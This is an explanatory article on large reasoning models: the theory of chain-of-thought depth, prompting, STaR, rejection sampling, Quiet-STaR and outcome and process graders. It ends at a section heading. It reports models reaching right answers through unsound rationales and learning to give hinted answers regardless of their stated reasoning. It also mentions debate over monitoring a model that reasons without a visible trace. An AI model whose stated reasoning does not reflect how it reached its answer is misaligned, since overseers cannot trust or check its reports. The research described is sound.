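# Large reasoning models: how thinking before answering works, how it is trained, and when it helps

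## What a reasoning model is and why writing out steps helps

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. The text of those steps is called the reasoning trace. Reasoning models are also called "large reasoning models" or "reasoning language models". *Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ as examples. The name describes the output and does not imply that the model reasons as a person does. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, compares it to the term "neural network", since artificial neural networks don't work like biological ones either.

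OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models popular in late 2024, and in July 2026 Raschka called them "a standard part of modern model releases". Leading models now write a trace by default, often with a setting for how much they write. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it drew attention for doing less of its work in writing. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) contrasted it with existing frontier models, which keep track of their work in an English "scratchpad".

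### One question, answered twice

Suppose someone asks: a shop has 15 boxes of 12 pens, sells 7 boxes and 5 loose pens, then takes delivery of 3 more boxes. How many pens does it have now? A model that answers directly produces "127" straight after the question, or perhaps "132" if the loose pens drop out of the calculation. A reasoning model first produces something like this:

> 15 boxes of 12 is 180 pens. Selling 7 boxes removes 84, which leaves 96. Taking away 5 loose pens leaves 91. The delivery adds 36, which makes 127. As a check, 15 − 7 + 3 is 11 boxes, or 132 pens, and taking away the 5 loose pens leaves 127 again.

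The model then gives its final answer, "127 pens". The question is the prompt, and the indented passage is the reasoning trace. Benchmarks usually score only the final answer. Many open models put special markers around the trace so that software can separate it from the answer or hide it from the user.

An ordinary language model will also write steps if the prompt asks for them or shows worked examples, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. A reasoning model differs in its training, which happens in stages. Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate a smaller set of example responses. Reinforcement learning has the model generate its own responses, scores them, and makes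 the high-scoring ones more likely. For reasoning models, the score often comes from a program. Raschka describes a reward of 1 or 0, depending on whether a maths checker or a set of software tests accepts the final answer.

### Why one pass through the network is shallow

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out in a form convenient for theory. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. A stack of layers transforms these vectors. In each layer, an attention step adds to each position's vector a weighted sum of information from that position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network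 converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass, so a response of 300 tokens takes 300 passes.

Developers fix the number of layers when they design the network. Qwen-2.5-32B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, has 64. Each vector in a layer can draw only on vectors from the layer below, so information moves up at most 64 layers before the model produces the next token. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer input as making the computation wider but never deeper. A pass does a vast amount of work in parallel, but it has no room for a long sequence of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. In the pen problem, 91 depends on 96, and 96 depends on 180 and 84. Four or five such dependencies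 fit easily within 64 layers, but five hundred would be much harder to fit if there were no shortcut through them.

Writing a token down gets around this. A result computed at the top of the network goes back in at the bottom as part of the next input, and the full stack of layers can then build on it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. This only works if the token carries a result. A row of dots gives the network more positions to work with but passes no result forward, which is how Li and colleagues explain an early experiment in which models that wrote only dots did no better than models that answered at once.

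Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) put numbers on the limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network into elementary operations on one or two numbers each and measure the longest path through them. (A sum of *n* numbers counts as log₂ *n* operations, because a circuit can add them in pairs.) For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the path through one pass is at most 4,490 operations with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion. Input length has little effect. The formula for the largest model is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* for a text of *T* tokens, so doubling the text adds 20 operations. But a trace of 1,000 tokens raises the limit about a thousandfold, to more than 11 million operations.

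This also says something about how the field has grown. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, computed a similar measure for many open models and found that it mostly follows the number of layers and has risen slowly over recent years. Developers got their extra serial computation from longer traces instead. (Looped designs, which run the same layers several times per token, could change that.)

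### What a transformer can compute with more steps

Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires, makes the argument exact. The relevant class for a single pass is TC⁰, the set of problems that can be solved by fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates, where the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length *n*. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided it stores its numbers with about log *n* bits. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes which problems the same transformer can solve if it may write some number of tokens first.

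| Tokens written before the answer, for input length *n* | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L, those solvable with memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | All regular languages, and nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| A polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

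Behind the table is one general result. Write *t*(*n*) for the number of tokens allowed, and CoT(*t*(*n*)) for the problems that some transformer solves with that many. Then

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*).

The left half means that a suitable transformer can do whatever a Turing machine (the standard abstract computer) does in *t*(*n*) steps if it writes roughly *t*(*n*) tokens, plus any needed to print the output. The right half limits the gain, because a machine with memory proportional to *t*(*n*) + log *n* can always simulate the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that a machine can simulate it in time roughly *n*² + *t*(*n*)², so a transformer that takes polynomially many steps can solve only problems in P.

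Merrill and Sabharwal prove the left half by constructing a transformer that uses its trace to keep track of another machine's state. The simplest case is a regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. One example is checking whether five cups in a row end up where they started after a list of *n* shuffles. The machine's state is the current order of the cups, which the transformer writes down as a token. On the next pass, attention retrieves the next shuffle from the input, the feed-forward step works out the new order, and the transformer writes that. After *n* + 1 tokens it has the answer. For a full Turing machine, each token instead records a change (the symbol written and the direction of movement), and attention finds the most recent change at the place the machine is now reading.

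Li and colleagues explain why log *n* tokens help so little. For an input of 1,000 symbols, log₂ *n* is about 10, and ten binary tokens can take only 1,024 different values. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one, so it doesn't need to work through the tokens in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal had left open a small gain, up to the class L, but found no concrete problem that would benefit. Li and colleagues put the logarithmic case back inside TC⁰ under their own assumptions about rounding, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list that bound in their survey. To go beyond TC⁰, the trace has to grow faster than the logarithm of the input length.

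These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters. As Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge, a limit on what a transformer can express is also a limit on what it can learn, but a proof that a good setting exists doesn't imply that training will find it. Their constructions also use an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. The separation between no steps and *n* steps depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open whether TC⁰ equals P, which contains NC¹.

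The theorems also describe inputs that grow without limit, which can be far from practice. Chen, Peng and Wu proved one bound without relying on any unproved conjecture. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated how long a prompt would have to be before this bound guaranteed a failure in Qwen-2.5-7B, and the length is a number with about 10³⁴ digits. The bound therefore can't be used to predict whether a model can do a page of algebra in one pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking such results to trained models a central challenge for the field.

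### What happens in trained models

The closest thing to a direct test of the theory comes from small networks trained on artificial problems. Li and colleagues trained transformers to compose permutations of five items, which is the same task as the cup problem. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing one of five. With steps, even shallow networks could learn the task. To check whether the steps helped simply by giving the networks more to learn from, a control group was trained to predict the same intermediate results but couldn't write them down and reuse them. It did worse than the networks that wrote out steps on all the serial problems.

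He and colleagues ran a similar task with 60 possible answers and measured how many shuffles a network could track in one pass. They gave their networks the correct running result at every position during training, so a shortage of feedback can't explain the failures. A network with 2 layers kept track of about 8 shuffles, one with 4 layers about 30, and one with 8 layers about 110. This is far more than one shuffle per layer, probably because a network can combine neighbouring shuffles in parallel and then combine the results. Combining them in pairs this way, 110 shuffles need only seven rounds. Networks that wrote one token per shuffle answered correctly at every length up to 128, the longest tested. When the researchers replaced those tokens with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing, which gives 1.7%.

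For large models, the evidence comes mainly from standard tests, and four come up often. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. MATH contains harder problems from high-school competitions, and many researchers use a 500-question subset, MATH-500. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong US high-school students, with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard for people outside the field, even with a search engine.

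Kurtulush tested Qwen-2.5-32B, which has no special training to reason, on 800 questions from GSM8K and 800 from MATH. One prompt asked for the answer alone, with output limited to 32 or 64 tokens, and the other asked for steps. With steps, accuracy rose from 39.9% to 93.8% on GSM8K and from 31.9% to 87.3% on MATH. The study is small and has a single author, but gaps of more than 50 points on 800 questions are not noise. Direct answers also became less accurate as problems needed more steps, while accuracy with written steps stayed roughly level, which fits the serial account.

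He and colleagues tested the effect of removing the written steps from open models already trained to reason. They let each model finish its trace, replaced the trace with filler, and forced an immediate answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by between 0.52 and 0.60 (on a scale from 0 to 1) across the four models, and the largest, Qwen3-32B, lost 0.82 on AIME 2024. Putting the sentences of the trace in random order changed accuracy by at most 0.045, presumably because one of the sentences still stated the answer. Some of the loss from erasing the trace may be due to the unfamiliar input, since the models weren't trained to answer after a page of filler. But four different ways of erasing the trace gave results within 0.11 of each other, so this is less likely to explain the whole drop.

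According to the theorems, a trace with one entry per shuffle is enough to solve the 60-answer task at any length. But Qwen3-32B, given the task in plain words and allowed its full trace, answered correctly 62% of the time on lists of four shuffles and 29% on lists of eight.

It is also unsettled which problems need a trace, because the answer changes as models improve. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that Astra looks able to "solve hard competition math problems entirely in its head". According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has stated that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If both are right, a model can solve much of competition mathematics without a trace, using at most twice the depth of a 2023 model, and the drops that He and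 colleagues measured on AIME reflect the particular models they tested more than the problems.

### The price of a longer trace

All this writing costs computation at answer time, or test-time compute. A common rule of thumb is 2 operations per active parameter per token: one multiplication and one addition for each parameter that takes part. ("Active" matters because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token.) A model with 32 billion active parameters therefore spends about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations on each token it writes. A direct answer with a short explanation, 300 tokens in all, comes to

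2 × (32 × 10⁹) × 300 ≈ 1.9 × 10¹³ operations,

and a response with a long trace, 15,000 tokens, comes to

2 × (32 × 10⁹) × 15,000 = 9.6 × 10¹⁴ operations,

which is fifty times as much. The rule ignores attention, whose cost per token rises with the length of the text so far, so the true ratio is somewhat higher.

Longer responses also take more time to generate. At 100 tokens per second, the short response takes 3 seconds and the long one takes two and a half minutes. Adding processors speeds up a single trace much less than a large batch of separate questions, because each token depends on the ones before it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that progress in machine learning requires more serial computation, and so asks whether it is time to invest in faster, lower-latency processors as well as more parallel ones.

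Polynomially many steps can still take a lot of computation. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for deciding whether one point in a network of one-way links can reach another takes about *n*² tokens for an input of *n* tokens. An input of 1,000 tokens therefore needs a trace of about a million tokens, or 6.4 × 10¹⁶ operations by the same rule. A conventional program solves this problem almost instantly.

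## Teaching models to write rationales, 2021 to 2024

Before 2024, researchers usually called a reasoning trace a "rationale" or a "chain of thought", and they were trying to get language models to write useful ones at all. "Rationale forcing" informally means making a model write its reasoning before it answers. The order matters because a model can base its answer only on text that comes before it.

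Developers have made models write rationales by prompting them, training them on written solutions, and requiring an output format. *PINTO* (2022) uses the term "prompted self-rationalization" when an unchanged model sees a few worked examples, and "fine-tuned self-rationalization" when developers train the model on questions paired with rationales, which are expensive to collect. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) requires an output format. It instructs the model to put its reasoning between a pair of markers and its answer in a box, and it scores format and accuracy separately.

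### Scratchpads

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the training text followed the method taught in school: 9 + 7 is 16, so write 6 and carry 1; 2 + 5 plus the carried 1 is 8; the answer is 86. The model was trained on the whole text, but at test time it was given only the question and had to write the scratchpad itself.

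The researchers fine-tuned models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad learned to add, while those without one failed even at the largest size. On sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger models with one did better than smaller ones. The researchers also took models trained with the scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. These models did not do significantly better than models trained only to answer directly, so the extra information in the training text doesn't seem to fully explain the scratchpad's benefit.

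Other tasks were harder. On evaluating polynomials, a scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7% for a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, and from 8.8% to 20.1% for a 137-billion-parameter model given only four worked examples. To predict the output of Python programs, the scratchpad listed each line as it ran, with the current value of every variable. Models apparently need many examples to learn to write such long intermediate text. With only 374 training problems, the scratchpad model scored 5.1%, against 10.3% for a model that answered directly. Nye and colleagues then had the model write about 17,000 more programs and ran them to generate correct scratchpads automatically. Training on these raised the scratchpad model to 17.3%, while the direct model, trained on the same extra programs, fell to 5.1%. Adding two more collections of code to the training data raised the scratchpad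 model to 26.6%.

A computer can produce the correct steps for sums and programs, but nobody has a program that writes out the reasoning for an arbitrary word problem. Nye and colleagues suggested using reinforcement learning instead, rewarding the model for correct answers, with less reward for longer scratchpads, and letting it learn how to use them.

### Asking for the steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write rationales without training them to do so. A few-shot prompt puts several solved questions before the new one. The solutions ordinarily give only the answer, but Wei and colleagues put the working first. They wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for all but one of their maths tests. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, for some of the models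 they tried.

| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA (Google) | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

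The best earlier result was 55%, from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a separately trained grader. PaLM narrowly beat it with eight examples in the prompt.

Small models did worse when they wrote out their steps, because the steps were fluent but made no sense. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for gains at around 100 billion parameters, although their own 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score. The threshold applied only to the models of 2022. Qwen-2.5-32B, from 2024, gained more than 50 points on the same test by writing out its steps.

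The gains also depended on the task. On problems that need a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without writing a rationale. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, GPT-3's score fell from 79.5% to 73.5% when it wrote rationales.

When the examples gave the working *after* the answer, LaMDA scored 6.1% on GSM8K, about the same as with no working, so the benefit doesn't come merely from helping the model retrieve relevant facts. The choice of examples also mattered, sometimes a lot. On a task about tracking a coin through a series of flips, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one author's worked examples and 71.4% with another's, compared with about 50% when the examples gave only the answers.

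Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples. Their method prompts the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step". The second repeats the first prompt and the model's response, then adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. The method raised the accuracy of a 2022 version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. It raised the accuracy of the largest PaLM model on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%. Prompting GPT-3 with eight worked examples still did better, scoring 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K.

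Kojima and colleagues tested sixteen prompt phrases on MultiArith. Accuracy was 57.5% with "Let's think", 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", which is slightly worse than adding no phrase. The phrase evidently has to get the model to write out steps.

Some of their other gains are less solid. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, measured accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but 12.7% is far below chance, which suggests that many of the direct answers came out in an unusable form. When the researchers ended both prompts with a plain "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them. The same change barely affected the MultiArith result.

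Reasoning models have made these phrases largely unnecessary. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, using three prompts. One asked for the answer, one prescribed a detailed method, and one demanded only a single letter. No model's accuracy differed significantly between the three. A reasoning model writes its trace before the visible answer, so it still reasons when told to answer with one letter.

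### STaR: training on the rationales that worked

Prompting does not change a model's parameters. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned prompted rationales into training data. Earlier work had trained models on thousands of explanations that people wrote, but STaR needs only a large set of questions with known answers and a handful of examples with rationales (ten for CommonsenseQA).

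Here is one round with invented numbers, for 1,000 five-option questions.

1. The model sees the ten examples and then a question, and writes a rationale and an answer. It does this once for each of the 1,000 questions.
2. A program compares the answers with the known ones. Suppose 440 are right. Those 440 rationales go into the training set.
3. For the 560 failures, the prompt now marks the correct option, and the model writes a rationale again. Suppose 320 of these end in the correct option. They go into the training set as well, with the hint deleted, as though the model had found its own way there.
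4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting 760 questions, rationales and answers.
5. The improved model attempts all 1,000 questions again. It might now solve 600 unaided, and hints might rescue 200 of the rest, which makes a training set of 800. The rounds go on until accuracy stops rising.

In step 4, fine-tuning always restarts from the original model to avoid overfitting (learning the particular examples too closely). Without hints, a question that the model never gets right would never enter the training set, so the model would learn nothing from it and progress would eventually stop. A hint gives the model the correct answer, and working backwards from that is easier than solving the question unaided.

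STaR looks like supervised fine-tuning, but it is close to a standard method in reinforcement learning called policy gradient. Write *x* for a question, *y* for its known answer, and *r̂* and *ŷ* for the rationale and answer that the model generates. Let the reward be 1 if *ŷ* = *y* and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward is

*J* = Σᵢ E[ 1(*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ) ],

where the expectation runs over everything the model might write. Training needs the gradient of *J*, the direction in which to change the parameters so that *J* rises fastest. The gradient of a probability *p* equals *p* times the gradient of log *p*, which turns the gradient of *J* into an average over samples:

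∇*J* = Σᵢ E[ 1(*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ) · ∇ log *p*(*ŷ*ᵢ, *r̂*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) ].

The first factor is 0 for a wrong answer, so the sample drops out. It is 1 for a right answer, which leaves the direction that makes this rationale and answer more likely, the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on the text. Throwing away the failures and fine-tuning on the rest is therefore a rough policy-gradient step with a reward of 0 or 1. It is rough because STaR takes a single sample per question, always choosing the most likely next token, and then makes many updates on the same batch. The hinted rationales match this description less closely because they come from a model that was given the answer, *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*), rather than from *p*(*r* | *x*). Zelikman and colleagues suggest treating them as an "off-policy" estimate, meaning one based on samples from a different distribution. Such an estimate would normally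 reweight each sample to correct for the difference, but STaR does not.

All the experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

| Method, with GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted for the answer only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Prompted with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

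A GPT-3 model thirty times larger, fine-tuned on answers only, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA, so STaR nearly made up for the difference in size. The hints hardly helped on GSM8K, where hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training questions. They helped more with adding long numbers. One round of training with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

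STaR's 10.7% on GSM8K was low even for 2022, when the largest PaLM model reached 56.9% with prompting alone. STaR requires a model that already answers correctly more often than chance, and it could not improve GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic.

### Right answers from wrong rationales

STaR's filter checks only the answer, not the rationale. One CommonsenseQA question says that a squirrel ran up to its home and asks where a small dog is likely to be barking. The correct answer is "tree", and Zelikman and colleagues report that their model gave this rationale: "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree (d)." The first sentence is true but doesn't support the answer. A rationale like this passes the filter, and fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to write others like it.

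How often this happens depends largely on how easy it is to guess the right answer. In the round above, suppose the model reasoned soundly on 300 of the 1,000 questions and in effect guessed on the other 700. With five options, about 140 of the guesses would be right, so the filter would keep 440 rationales, nearly a third of them worthless. With two options, about 350 guesses would be right, and the worthless rationales would outnumber the sound ones. Zelikman and colleagues call this a limitation of the method and leave open how to filter out bad reasoning when guesses are often right.

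A model is much less likely to reach the right answer by luck when the answer is a number. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's rationales that led to correct answers on GSM8K, and judged that only one or two had done so by chance (they report two in the main text and one in the appendix). In the example they print, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go inside to eat, and the question is how many remain. The model worked out that 12 swim and 12 eat, but skipped the subtraction and gave 12 as the answer, which happens to be correct.

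Training on hints can teach a model to give the hinted answer regardless of its reasoning. In some experiments, the researchers kept hints in part of the training data, and the model learned that the hinted option was always the final answer. When asked where a man might wait for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, but concluded "train station", the hinted option.

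The rationales still seem to have improved overall. Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and they were 30% more likely to rank STaR's above those from prompting alone. They also preferred STaR's rationales to ones written by people, but this is weak evidence of their quality, because one version of the human-written collection repeats "This word was most relevant" more than 150 times.

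### Many samples per question

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can collect several rationales per question, whereas STaR keeps at most one in each round. As *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) defines this method, a model generates multiple responses to each question, a program discards those with wrong final answers, and the rest become extra training data. With 1,000 questions and ten samples each, a model that is right 40% of the time produces 4,000 training examples. A stronger model than the one being trained, such as GPT-4, can also generate the responses, which makes the method a form of distillation (training on another model's outputs).

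The benefit comes from variety among the kept solutions. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) shows several kept solutions to one problem that all reach the answer 10, some in two steps and others in one. The pen problem from the previous section can likewise be solved by counting pens or by counting boxes, and a model trained on both solutions sees more than one way to set up such a problem.

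*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) treats STaR and rejection-sampling fine-tuning as one family, because both minimise the same loss,

*L* = −E[ log π(*a*, *S* | *q*) ],

where *q* is a question, *S* the steps, *a* the answer, π the model's probability, and the average runs over the solutions that passed the filter. In terms of the policy gradient, ten samples also give a better estimate of the expectation than a single one.

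Zelikman and colleagues had tried something similar to rejection sampling and advised against it. They replaced the hints with more random sampling, and the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained with neither hints nor added randomness. More randomness produced more right answers from bad reasoning, and on arithmetic the scratchpads became nonsense. Rejection sampling nevertheless became widely used for mathematics, probably because later models were already much better at the problems, so more of their right answers came from sound reasoning.

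The method is biased towards easy questions, because each question contributes one example every time the model solves it, and questions it never solves are left out. It also throws away every failed attempt. V-STaR, a 2024 successor to STaR, used the failures to train a grader that picks among the model's answers. *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, a 2025 survey, reports a gain of 4% to 17% on common code and maths tests.

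### Quiet-STaR: rationales for ordinary text

STaR and rejection sampling both need questions with known answers. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, tried to remove this requirement by training on any text. The next words in the text serve as the answer, and a good rationale makes them easier to predict.

During training, the model generates short rationales, called thoughts, after every token of a passage. A small added network then compares the model's state with and without the thought and decides how far the thought should influence the prediction. This is needed because an untrained model's thoughts mostly get in the way. Finally, each thought earns a reward according to how well the model predicts the next several tokens:

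reward = log *p* − log *p̄*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the true next tokens after this thought, and *p̄* is the average over all the thoughts tried at the same place. If two thoughts lead to probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.2, and the rewards are about +0.41 and −0.69. Training makes the better thought more likely. The researchers found it more stable to ignore negative rewards, so in practice the worse thought has no effect, just as a wrong answer has none in STaR.

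In one example, the next part of a web page explains how to make magnesium nitride. In its thought, the model begins to write out the reaction, starting with magnesium, and this helps it predict that the next step is heating the metal. Most tokens don't benefit from a thought, so the average improvement was small, and the gains came mainly on tokens that were hard to predict.

Quiet-STaR trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on web pages rich in mathematics, then tested it on questions it had not trained on, without asking for written working. Accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. Training on more general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. These gains came from unlabelled text, but ordinary written steps helped far more. When the same model without Quiet-STaR wrote out its reasoning eight times and took the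 most common answer, it got 40.6% on a sample of 128 GSM8K questions. Adding the quiet thoughts raised this to 47.7%, a gain of only nine questions.

Quiet-STaR also required a lot of compute. With 16-token thoughts, the setting used for the general web text, the model generated at least 17 tokens for every token of output. The method could not decide in advance when thinking was worthwhile.

From late 2024, developers turned to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, the approach behind o1 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's training also rewarded the model for keeping to a required format. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* uses a step much like STaR's hint step in this newer kind of training. It shows the model part of a written solution, along with the model's own earlier attempt and the scores that attempt received, and asks for a new solution that mentions neither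 the attempt nor the scores.

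## Grading answers and grading steps, 2021 to 2026

STaR and rejection sampling check solutions against known answers. New questions don't come with known answers, so researchers trained a second model, a grader, to predict whether a solution is right. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score, and a process reward model scores each step. Papers also call either kind a "verifier". A grader can choose among finished solutions or supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

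### What the graders learn from

Suppose a model gets the pen problem wrong like this:

> 15 boxes of 12 is 180 pens. Selling 7 boxes removes 84, which leaves 106. Taking away 5 loose pens leaves 101. The delivery adds 36, which makes 137.

The outcome label is 0, because the answer should be 127. The process labels are 1 for the first step and 0 for the second, where 180 − 84 should be 96. The last two steps are harder to label, since their arithmetic is right but the starting number is wrong.

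Write *y* for the label of a solution and *r* for the grader's score, a number between 0 and 1. The usual loss for an outcome reward model, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, also use, is the cross-entropy:

*L* = −[ *y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*) ].

A score of 0.9 costs about 0.11 if the solution is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are expensive. A process reward model adds up the same loss over the *K* steps of the solution, each with its own label and score:

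*L* = −Σᵢ [ *y*ᵢ log *r*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *r*ᵢ) ], for *i* = 1 to *K*.

Many datasets avoid the problem of later steps by recording only where the first error occurs. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the loss for this case. If the first error is at step *j*, training maximises log *r*₁ + … + log *r*ⱼ₋₁ + log(1 − *r*ⱼ) and ignores later steps. For the pen solution, this is log *r*₁ + log(1 − *r*₂).

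A program can easily produce outcome labels for any question with a known answer. Step labels are much harder to get, and most research on process reward models has been about where to find them.

### Verifiers for grade-school problems

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and trained outcome graders for it. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the 7,500 training problems and used it to generate 100 solutions to each. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, then trained a grader on these labels. For each test problem, the fine-tuned model generated 100 solutions, and the one the grader scored highest became the answer, a procedure called best-of-N.

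The first model went through the training problems only twice. With more passes, its single best guess kept improving, but its solutions became too similar, and it was less likely to solve a problem at least once in 100 attempts.

The grader gave a score after every token and was trained with a squared-error loss, (*r* − *y*)², instead of cross-entropy. A score halfway through a solution therefore estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. Graders that scored only the finished text learned faster at first but soon overfitted. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that scoring every token encourages the grader to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the answer.

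With a grader, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion without one. The larger model with its own grader scored 55% on GSM8K, which PaLM later narrowly beat. The smaller model's accuracy rose as it wrote more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then fell. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the grader scores very highly. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large model with a small grader did much better than a small model with a large grader, which suggests that the graders often relied on fairly crude cues.

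### Right answers and sound reasoning

Outcome labels, like STaR's filter, accept right answers reached by bad reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often this happens on GSM8K. They reported both the rate of wrong final answers and a "trace error", the share of correct answers where people found at least one wrong step in the reasoning.

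For their process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution. The researchers removed about a fifth of the data, mainly because annotators disagreed, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The table shows results for a 70-billion-parameter model that wrote 96 solutions per problem. "Trained on its own right answers" is their version of STaR, which used no human-written solutions except five examples in the prompt.

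| Training of the model | How it chose among solutions | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own right answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Its own right answers | Outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
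| Solutions the outcome grader preferred | Outcome grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Training on right answers alone gave nearly as many correct answers as training on human solutions, but more of them were reached through faulty steps. Using a grader reduced both wrong answers and faulty steps, and the kind of grader made little difference. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is about two of the 200 problems that people checked, and the 4.4% could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.3%, depending on whether one or both raters had to object.

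The outcome grader reduced trace error, which is surprising because it was trained without step labels. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a grader to learn to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to the right answer.

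### PRM800K

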